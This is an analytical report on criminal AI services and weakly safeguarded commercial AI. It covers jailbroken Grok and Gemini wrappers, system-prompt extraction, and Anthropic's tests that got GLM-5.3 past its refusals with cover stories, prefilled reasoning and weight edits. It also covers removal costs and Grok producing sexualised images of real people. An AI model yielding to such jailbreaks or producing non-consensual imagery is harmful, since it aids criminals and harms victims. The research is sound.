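Xanthorox is the best-documented case of a criminal service running on another company's model. Its seller says that it uses custom-built models on its own servers. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo describe testing this claim for the security company Trend Micro. When they asked the chatbot for its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places before every conversation, it supplied them. The instructions contained a jailbreak, which a seller would be unlikely to need for its own model. Its answers also identified it as a Gemini Pro model. Trend Micro told Google, which investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing Google's models in breach of its rules.

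Of the services in the table, Xanthorox may also come closest to a case of a seller removing safety training. When the researchers asked the chatbot what further training it had received, it described examples designed to make it drop its inhibitions and act as a flirtatious woman. Such training would go further than a jailbreak, but the only evidence for it is the chatbot's own description, which might be made up.

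ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the code of Kriminal's website, which any visitor's browser downloads, listed the AI companies that Kriminal used and described Grok as the main engine for all chats. ThreatDown also got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, a jailbreak attached to every request, and to name its model. The chatbot answered that it was Grok 4, although the code listed only versions of Grok 3. Both methods pointed to Grok, but the mismatch in versions is a good reason not to rely too heavily on a chatbot's description of itself.

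The code also listed Anthropic's Claude, for work on long documents. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, points out that the code is the only evidence of this and that nobody knows how Kriminal got access to Claude. Kriminal had told potential customers that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (an API lets one program send requests to another). SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that Grok's terms forbid jailbreaking it and reselling its answers. As of 19 August, neither xAI nor Anthropic had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts involved.

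The evidence of which models the two WormGPT imitations use is weaker, because it comes almost entirely from the chatbots' own output. Simonovich used jailbreaks to extract their system prompts. One chatbot's output stated that it ran on Grok. The other's system prompt named Mixtral, and its output included correct technical details of Mixtral's design, though these are public. Simonovich concluded "with high confidence" that this was a Mixtral model. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* more cautiously calls both origins likely. Simonovich also thinks the seller of the Mixtral service probably trained the model further on criminal material, but offers no direct evidence.

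xAI can try to shut a service down by looking for the seller's system prompt and cancelling the account, but Mistral has no such control over copies of Mixtral, because the model is open-weight. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, neither company responded to repeated requests for comment.

Unit 42 presents WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT as purpose-built criminal models, but its findings don't establish this. WormGPT 4's developers will not say whether they trained a model or jailbroke one. KawaiiGPT's maker claims to have built a custom model, and Unit 42 leaves open whether that is true. The claim is probably false, since *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes KawaiiGPT as a wrapper that relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2. KawaiiGPT's files were public, so other researchers could check this.

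WormGPT 4's prices are also a little suspicious. Lifetime access with unlimited use costs less than five months at the monthly rate. A seller who paid an AI company for every request would presumably lose money on a heavy user, unless the access was stolen or the seller did not expect the service to last.

Luciferus is the most likely of these services to run on an uncensored model of its own. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found it on a hacking forum in August 2026. The seller claims to use a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify that, and thinks with low confidence that the service uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models. If so, the seller may have removed Qwen's safety training, but could just as well have downloaded a copy that someone else had altered. The seller advertises monthly prices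 of $35, $55 and $75 on the forum, but $22, $34.75 and $47.14 on the website.

The companies that published these reports all sell protection against cybercrime, and some of the reports recommend the company's own products, so they have a reason to make criminal AI sound alarming. But they mostly found that the sellers of criminal AI had exaggerated, and a service that runs on a jailbroken Grok is less alarming than a secret criminal model would have been. Their findings about which model each service uses are therefore more believable than their general warnings about the market.

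The reports contain much less about how well the newer services work. Unit 42 had WormGPT 4 write a ransom note and a script that encrypts a victim's PDF files. Unit 42 describes the script as both "functional" and "rudimentary". Sophos asked Luciferus for a program to control someone else's computer and received source code, which it did not run. Sancho and colleagues thought Xanthorox wrote clear and effective malicious code, but it could not search the internet and lacked information about fairly recent security flaws. They suspect the seller keeps it offline partly because Google might notice a customer browsing malicious websites.

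These are a few examples that the companies chose to show, without success rates to compare with those from 2023. The newer services can probably do more than the old ones because they use better models, but the reports don't measure how much more.

### How big is the market?

Accounts of the market's size differ. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports a surge in criminal AI tools, based on a talk by Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon. Ciancaglini and Sancho thought at the end of 2025 that the market was thriving but had settled down, with a few established sellers replacing the new brands that used to appear every week. They found no criminal group running a model it had built itself, which they consider unsurprising because it is far cheaper to exploit models that AI companies have already spent billions on.

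New names have kept appearing since then, including Kriminal, Luciferus and MessiahGPT. Sellers market MessiahGPT for ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*). *DIG AI* (Underhill, 2026) describes another uncensored service, which researchers first identified in 2025. But the number of brands is a poor measure of the market, because a seller can create a new one by writing a new system prompt and a new advertisement. Rapid7 regards most of the smaller names as disposable labels that help sellers recover after a shutdown or a loss of reputation.

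Most figures for how many people use these services come from the sellers. KawaiiGPT claims over 500 registered users. The Telegram channel for WormGPT 4 had 571 subscribers, and the one for the Mixtral-based WormGPT had about 7,500, but subscribers don't necessarily buy anything and some are presumably researchers. Kriminal's website claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At Kriminal's price of ten cents a message, those messages would have brought in $1,840. Subscriptions could have earned more if people paid for messages they never sent. Even so, the business was probably small if these are the figures the seller chose to advertise.

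University researchers have looked for signs of demand in what criminals write to each other. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the dark-web forum Dread, counted 109 mentions of WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar names, and cites them as evidence of a "measurable presence". That is fair, but a mention may be a recommendation, a question or a complaint about being cheated.

Sellers also compete with cheaper alternatives. Rapid7 found criminals selling stolen accounts for ordinary AI services, which give the buyer a leading model at someone else's expense. Criminals with little to spend often still default to these accounts or to free tools. Others can avoid sellers by building their own tools. In a 2025 study, Lin and colleagues found do-it-yourself instructions on forums that included ways to build a substitute for WormGPT or FraudGPT.

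The broadest evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from criminal communities, spanning more than 15 years. The study found a lot of interest in AI, but most of the criminals who had adopted it were using mainstream products rather than special criminal ones. The main users already had technical skills and wanted help with routine programming. Beginners, the expected customers for a criminal chatbot, got little out of AI coding tools and did better with ready-made attack scripts. They also wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for that company. The study covers the ordinary criminal underground, not organised crime groups or governments, and it came out before Kriminal and Luciferus appeared.

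## When does it pay a criminal to remove safety training?

Researchers have found many criminals who use AI, but hardly any who removed a model's safety training themselves. One possible reason is that removing it is rarely worth the effort, since criminals have several other ways to get answers they can use.

### The options

Hosted models run on an AI company's computers, while local models run on a computer that the criminal owns or rents. Mainstream chatbots and most wrapper services use hosted models. Uncensored models are usually local.

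| Option | What the criminal pays for | Who can see the requests | Why an attempt may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream chatbot under a pretext | An account, and new ones after bans | The AI company | The model refuses, or a filter blocks the answer |
| Wrapper service | The seller's fee | The AI company and the seller | The jailbreak stops working, or the seller is a fraud |
| Ready-made uncensored model | Computing | Whoever owns the computer | The model is weak, or somebody altered it badly |
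| Removing safety training oneself | Computing, and skilled work at the start | Whoever owns the computer | The model is weak, or the removal damages it |

A wrapper service partly hides its customers from the AI company, which sees the seller's account instead of theirs. But the seller knows what they asked for.

### What a usable answer costs

One way to compare the options is by the cost of each usable output, such as an email worth sending or a program that runs:

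cost per usable output = (fee + labour + expected loss from detection, per attempt) / share of outputs that are usable

The expected loss is the probability that somebody detects the attempt, multiplied by what detection would cost the criminal. The figures in this example are illustrative:

| Cost per attempt | Hosted model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Fee or computing | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| Labour (two minutes at $30 an hour) | $1.00 | $1.00 |
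| Expected loss from detection | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Total | $1.55 | $1.15 |

If 60% of the hosted model's outputs are usable, each usable one costs $1.55 / 0.6, or $2.58. The local model can be noticeably worse and still cost less per usable output, as long as more than about 45% of its outputs are usable, since $1.15 / 0.45 is roughly the same amount.

Most of that advantage comes from privacy. If misuse were never detected, the hosted model would cost $1.75 per usable output, and 63% of the local model's outputs would have to be usable to match it. The expected loss of 50 cents could represent a 1% chance of losing a $50 account, which is about what a small-time fraudster risks. If each attempt instead gave an extortion gang a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing an operation worth $100,000, the expected loss would be $10, and a local model would be cheaper even if only 7% of its outputs were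 usable. Two criminals who face the same prices can therefore sensibly choose different models.

The ten cents for computing assumes that the criminal keeps the hardware busy. The large model GLM-5.2 can run on eight H200 data-centre chips, according to Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Anthropic puts the price of computing at about $2 per chip per hour (cited in Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*), so eight chips would cost $16 an hour. One person who spends two minutes on each attempt makes 30 attempts an hour, at 53 cents of computing each. The local model then costs $1.58 per attempt and needs a usable share of 61%. To get computing down to ten cents per attempt, the criminal would have to make 160 attempts an hour, which takes more than five people or a lot of automation. A small model on a home computer avoids the rental bill but will probably give fewer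 usable answers.

The formula also gives a usable output the same value whichever model produced it. That is roughly true of phishing emails. But if a task is too hard for the local model, the model's usable share is zero, and more privacy does not make up for that. Whether a criminal gains from removing safety training therefore depends heavily on how good open-weight models are.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

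UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking combines two kinds of test. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older, at every level of difficulty. The seven-month figure comes from long attacks on simulated networks. In one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking when it came out.

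UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it has trouble sticking to a long plan, though the result is the same for a criminal. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reports a similar pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.2 did best on short, well-defined technical tasks, and less well on attacks with many stages and on open-ended searches for new flaws.

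On tasks that both models solved every time, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Because every attempt succeeded, these are also the costs per usable output. They leave out labour and the risk of detection, and they are based on the developers' advertised prices, not the cost of running a model privately.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6's. One of its tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into an attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI reported that a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 32%.

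GLM-5.3 closed more of the gap. Z.ai compared it with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in its own figures, reported by the journalists Baptista and Chen. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared it with the older Claude Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Vonk gives the detailed results of that study and of a second assessment by CAISI.

| ExploitBench results from | Open-weight model | Closed model |
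|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| Z.ai, August | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3: 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| Anthropic, September | GLM-5.3: 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |

Anthropic's percentages are much lower because it counted only complete attacks, 50 and 56 out of 410 attempts, and the difference between those two counts could be chance. CAISI gave partial credit and, in September, took the best of three attempts. The two also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic found it nearly level with a five-month-old model, and CAISI placed it about four months behind the best US models. These findings agree fairly well, which matters because Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

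When UK AISI published its estimate, it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview had made in April. By Anthropic's measure, one did within about five months. A second Anthropic test required models to take full control of a program in 100 pieces of open-source software. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

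Long tasks remain harder for the open-weight model GLM-5.3 than for Mythos 5. In Z.ai's timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. With four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 and Mythos 5 another 66. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would reduce the share of its work that any operator could use.

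An expert can use even a smaller model cheaply. An Anthropic researcher had the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turn a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, and 20 minutes of the researcher's attention. The labour adds $10 at the $30 an hour used in the example above. A beginner might spend far more and still fail.

All these comparisons probably overstate the gap between open-weight and closed models for a criminal. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Criminals can't have those safeguards switched off, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations. A criminal therefore has to compare an open-weight model with the publicly available closed models, including their safeguards. By that standard, GLM-5.2 may already have been ahead for some kinds of hacking,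 since Claude Opus 4.7's refusals kept SaferAI from finishing its hacking test on that model.

### When there is little to remove

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests for hacking help that CAISI gave it, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which also tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI had the model work as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, with no criminal purpose stated, it refused none. It also refused none in the SaferAI tests that The Next Web reported.

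The model therefore refuses much more because of a stated purpose than because of the work itself. An operator who presents a break-in as an ordinary technical problem may meet no refusals, and so have no reason to remove the safety training. This adds a fifth option to the four in the table: running an unaltered open-weight model without revealing the purpose. It offers the privacy of an uncensored model without the cost of making one or the risk that somebody damaged it. Some criminals seem to have noticed this. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak, and screenshots from the forums showed that very simple pretexts had worked.

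Hiding the purpose from the AI works less well if the task makes it obvious. A request for a ransom note is hard to disguise. An agent that spends hours inside a victim's network could also come across evidence of what it is really doing and stop.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in a simulation where it was supposed to attack a critical system. The model refused when asked directly. The researchers then tried three ways to get around the refusal, 50 times each. The model complied in 64% of attempts when given a cover story about an authorised exercise, and in 92% when the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning as if it had already agreed. After they modified its weights to remove the refusals, it complied every time.

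Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This description is slightly generous, because only the cover story really tested the safeguards. The other two methods need a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. However, a criminal who wants to use Claude faces the same restrictions.

Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 chip-hours, or roughly $4,400. The model had refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%, and it did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200.

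Whether removing safety training is worth the money depends on how often the model would otherwise refuse, and for work it never refuses, the money is wasted. Suppose that an attempt costs $1.15, as in the earlier example, and that 70% of the answers the model doesn't refuse are usable. With a cover story that works 64% of the time, each usable answer costs $2.57. If the altered model never refuses, the cost falls to $1.64, a saving of 92 cents. An experienced team would recover its $1,200 after about 1,300 usable answers, and a team that spent $4,400 would need about 4,800. If the criminals already had a method that worked 92% of the time, they would save only 14 cents per answer, and even the $1,200 removal would take 8,400 usable answers to pay for itself.

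By this calculation, removal is worthwhile for a large automated fraud but not for a handful of break-ins. But most criminals never have to make the calculation. According to Vonk, altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Once one person has paid for the removal, everybody else can download the result. Doing it themselves makes sense mainly for people who want a model that nobody has altered yet, or who don't trust a stranger's copy. Their distrust may be justified, because such copies sometimes have faulty formatting files or are heavily compressed.

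### Do criminals still have a reason to use hosted models?

Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 removed a deterrent to attackers by giving them a capable model they could run in private. Previously, attackers who wanted a capable agent had to use a hosted one, which meant setting up fake accounts, talking the model into helping, and leaving a record. If the company later discovered them, it could expose their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this discouraged many attackers. He expects criminals to start renting out access to privately run models, much as they already sell malicious software and stolen passwords.

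Saxe wrote this within about two weeks of the model's release, so it is a prediction. It fits the formula, where a large expected loss from detection favours local models even when they are much worse. It also has some support from people who track cybercrime. An analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios that attackers who used to buy criminal chatbots, jailbreaks and stolen keys can now build their own equivalents with GLM-5.2. In August, Axios reported that researchers had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source agents.

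The other view is that criminals stay with hosted models because these are better. The best evidence for this is sellers' behavior. Kriminal was running mainly on a jailbroken Grok in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2 became available for anyone to download, although its seller had good reason to want a supplier that couldn't cut it off. The forum study by Hughes, Collier and Thomas also supports this view, but it predates the strongest open-weight models.

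Many criminals may choose hosted models for their ease of use rather than their quality. A reader who commented on Saxe's post was surprised that criminals had not taken up DeepSeek's very capable V4 models as they had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The reader guessed that large models are hard to set up, and that criminals worry about monitoring if they pay another company to run one for them. The reader also noted that GLM-5.2 can't take images as input, which makes it less useful for work such as designing websites. The security consultant who described the Russian forums made a related point, that criminals want to use AI on a large scale but don't yet have the skill to match. If ease of use is the main reason, a better open-weight model will not change much for these criminals until somebody offers it as a convenient service.

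The available evidence also leans towards hosted models because their misuse is easier to record, whatever criminals prefer. An AI company can count the accounts it bans and publish what their owners were doing. When a gang runs a model on its own hardware, nobody else receives a record, so investigators have to infer its use from traces on a victim's network or from a seized computer. A rise in private use could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

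If free models have removed the reason to use hosted ones, stolen accounts for mainstream chatbots should get cheaper, wrapper services should move to open-weight models, and police should find such models on the servers they seize. Continued use of hosted models by small-time fraudsters would be weak evidence against this view, since they lose little when a company bans them. Skilled extortion gangs have the most to lose from a company's records, so if they kept appearing among the banned accounts long after June 2026, that would suggest hosted models were still useful enough to justify the risk.

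## Why do lawful companies run weakly safeguarded AI?

Lawful companies weaken safeguards for financial reasons, some of them respectable. Their customers are mostly not committing crimes, and refusals annoy honest ones, such as a novelist writing a murder scene, a nurse asking about overdoses, or a security tester attacking a client's network with permission. Filters and moderators cost money, and stricter filters block more innocent requests. Companies that rely on subscriptions or advertising also gain when people stay longer, and sexual or emotional conversation keeps some people for hours.

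Weak safeguards can also hurt a company. Victims can sue it, and regulators can fine it or shut it out of a country. App stores can remove its app, and advertisers may not want to appear beside its output. Payment firms can act faster than any court. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Civitai, a website for sharing image-generating models, had lost its card processor over explicit content. Civitai banned models made to depict real people that month.

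In an invented example, a company has a million subscribers who each pay $120 a year. Strong safeguards would drive away 2% of them, losing the company $2.4 million a year, and would cost another $1 million to run. If weak safeguards bring a 5% chance each year of a $50 million judgment, the expected cost is $2.5 million, so they are cheaper by $900,000. If the chance is 10%, they are more expensive by $1.6 million. The harm to victims enters the calculation only if somebody can make the company pay for it.

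### Grok's images of real people

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. People can use it in its own app or by tagging it in a post on the social network X. For most of 2025 it ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees to describe how xAI tried to catch up. Musk promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. The company released flirtatious companions, one of which had instructions to act jealous and possessive. It also loosened its rules on sexual material. Staff who labelled Grok's outputs originally skipped such material so that the model would not learn to make it, but by summer 2025 that rule had changed.

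X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to "undress" somebody since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. The xAI team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of the year, compared with dozens at rivals.

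In December xAI built its image editor into X, where anyone with an account could use it. On December 31, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

Several groups tried to count the images. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from a company that collects posts on X, which showed that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The journalists ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to identify sexual images, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, analyzed a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result. The research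 group AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) while Grok was still posting them in large numbers. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a one-day count by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people).

| Count | Period | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | At least 41% of images were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
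| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of women, men or children, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Up to early January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |

These counts are closer than they look. If 53% of images showed people in minimal clothing and 81% of those people were women, about 43% of all images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the 41% in the first row. The 1.8 million images over nine days average about 8,300 an hour, not far above Oh's figure. CCDH's estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children.

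The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects the estimate of 3 million sexualised images. The definition matters much more. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. That would include an invented woman in a bikini or a sexualised picture that somebody requested of themselves. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. The number of images made without consent is therefore unknown.

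The estimate for children is less certain. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which CCDH scaled up to 23,338 over 11 days. With so few images in the sample, chance alone puts the 95% range at roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. Even the low end is a terrible number for 11 days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the finding as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure is a central estimate, and a sexualised image of a child may or may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

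All four counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. Herald Business reports that xAI's models generated 10 billion images a month in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate they would have made about 3 billion in nine days, nearly 700 times the number Grok posted on X. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the private images were of real people. Herald Business also repeats a claim by two former employees, first published by The Information, that over half of Grok's traffic involves pornography or sexual role-play.

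Some victims have come forward. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the website MuslimGirl, sued xAI and X on 18 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her complaint, which is still untested in court. She had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab. Several accounts asked Grok to sexualise it, and Grok allegedly posted pictures of her in lingerie, without the hijab, and with a racial slur written on her forehead. When she reported the pictures, X allegedly hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

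### Did the images pay?

Grok became more popular. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads between 1 and 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, and the app entered Apple's top ten. X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. Some of the new users may have come because the scandal was in the news, or to try a new version of the model.

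The effect on revenue is harder to find. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and then had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026) reports that revenue from subscriptions to Grok and X rose by $365 million in 2025 and by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026. Advertising revenue fell by $100 million in that quarter, which SpaceX blamed on an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. The images may have brought in subscribers and driven away advertisers, but the accounts don't separate these effects. The AI division lost over $6 billion in 2025, so it was under pressure to find revenue. Social Media Today reports that SpaceX plans to increase X's revenue by raising engagement.

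As of December 2025, before most of the images existed, SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, only part of it for complaints about Grok. By the spring of 2026, it had told investors in writing that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carried a higher risk of producing "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", and it was still selling the product. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that the company also warned that investigations could cost it access to some countries, as had already happened.

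X responded on 8 January by limiting image generation on the network to paying users, which cut the volume sharply, though critics accused it of charging for abuse. A week later it stopped Grok's account on X from putting real people in bikinis and similar clothing. Neither change covered Grok's own app or website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images of people after users told it those people did not consent.

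Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors from Grok, and that it refuses to produce anything illegal. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes a company statement blaming users, who it said had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may be true of some users, but it is hard to believe that it explains millions of images, most of which seem to have needed only a short public request. Grok is probably the clearest large case of harm that a company tolerated for profit, although much of the evidence about motive comes from former employees, some of them anonymous.

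As of early December 2026, the main proceedings were still open:

- **European Union.** The European Commission opened an investigation in January into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The €120 million fine that X received in December 2025 was for something else, according to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, who lists failures of transparency such as misleading blue checkmarks.
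- **Britain.** The media regulator, Ofcom, announced in October that it had begun to decide whether X had met its legal duties.
- **Private lawsuits.** Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations, or to move it to Texas.
- **American states.** Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, the first states to do so, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*.

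Virginia alleges that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the two states want remedies including civil penalties and the return of illegal profits. Taking back the profits would be the strongest deterrent, since a company that expects to keep them may treat a penalty as a cost of doing business.

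### Character.AI

Unlike Grok's victims, most of whom had never asked it for anything, the people harmed at Character.AI were its customers. The company let users talk for as long as they liked with invented characters, many of them romantic, and for years it let teenagers do so. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, sued in September 2025.

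The company's product was long, emotional conversations, so any safeguard that interrupted them made it less appealing. The company also had little money for careful supervision. Its chief executive told CNBC in October 2025 that it had about 20 million monthly users and was on track for annual revenue of $50 million, or about $2.50 a year per user. That month, a year after Garcia's lawsuit, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats.

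In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with families in four states, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms. Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths, which is hard to establish in any suicide. The lawsuits identify the victims and describe the conversations, but they can't show how many other users were harmed or how many felt better for having someone to talk to.

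The company declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had once been valued at a billion dollars, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, about 3% of that value, though the sale still needed a court's approval. Weak safeguards do not fully explain the bankruptcy, since the company had also lost its founders and earned little from each user. The service will continue under the new owner. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, and the company says it will not hand over the accounts and data of under-18s.

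### Applications that undress people

Grok and Character.AI had many harmless uses as well as harmful ones. But an undressing app generates a nude image from a photograph of a clothed person, and there is seldom an innocent reason to do that to somebody else's picture. If the operator refused harmful requests, it would have almost nothing to sell.

Estimates of what these services earn vary a lot. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 undressing websites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. It estimated that 18 of the sites had made between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in six months. The often-quoted figure of $36 million a year comes from doubling the top of that range, while doubling the bottom gives about $5 million. The range is wide because Indicator didn't have the sites' accounts and had to work from subscription prices,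 traffic to payment providers and a guess at how many visitors pay.

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, arrived at a much higher number when it looked at mobile apps in January 2026. It found 102 apps in the Apple and Google stores that could digitally undress people, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in lifetime revenue. But many were general image editors or face-swapping apps, and most of their customers may never have used them to undress anyone. The finding is stronger evidence about the stores, which had approved all the apps and take a share of sales. Apple and Google removed some of the apps after the group contacted them.

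The websites also depend on large, respectable companies for hosting, sign-in and advertising. In June 2025, Meta sued the maker of CrushAI, an undressing app, for repeatedly getting advertisements past Meta's reviewers. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes a post on X that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour naked, and says that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's attempts to research the problem.

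The number of victims is even less certain than the revenue, because most images stay private and most victims never learn that they exist. An older forum, Mr. Deepfakes, gives some idea of the scale. Conger and colleagues report that researchers found it hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Many of the known victims of undressing apps are schoolgirls targeted by classmates. A teenager in New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff in October 2025 over a picture made from a photograph taken when she was 14.

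Lawsuits have closed some of the sites. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in 2024, and by June 2025 ten were offline or no longer available in California. One operator agreed to pay $100,000, a small sum compared with Indicator's estimates. A closed site can also reopen under a new name. A European Union ban on undressing tools took effect in the first week of December 2026.

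### False content in bulk

Some publishers use AI to produce thousands of pages, books or videos without the safeguard of having a person check each one before publication. Each item earns only a little from advertising or sales, so checking it can easily cost more than it brings in. These publishers can use ordinary models rather than uncensored ones, because safety training isn't meant to stop a model from writing an obituary or a book about herbs.

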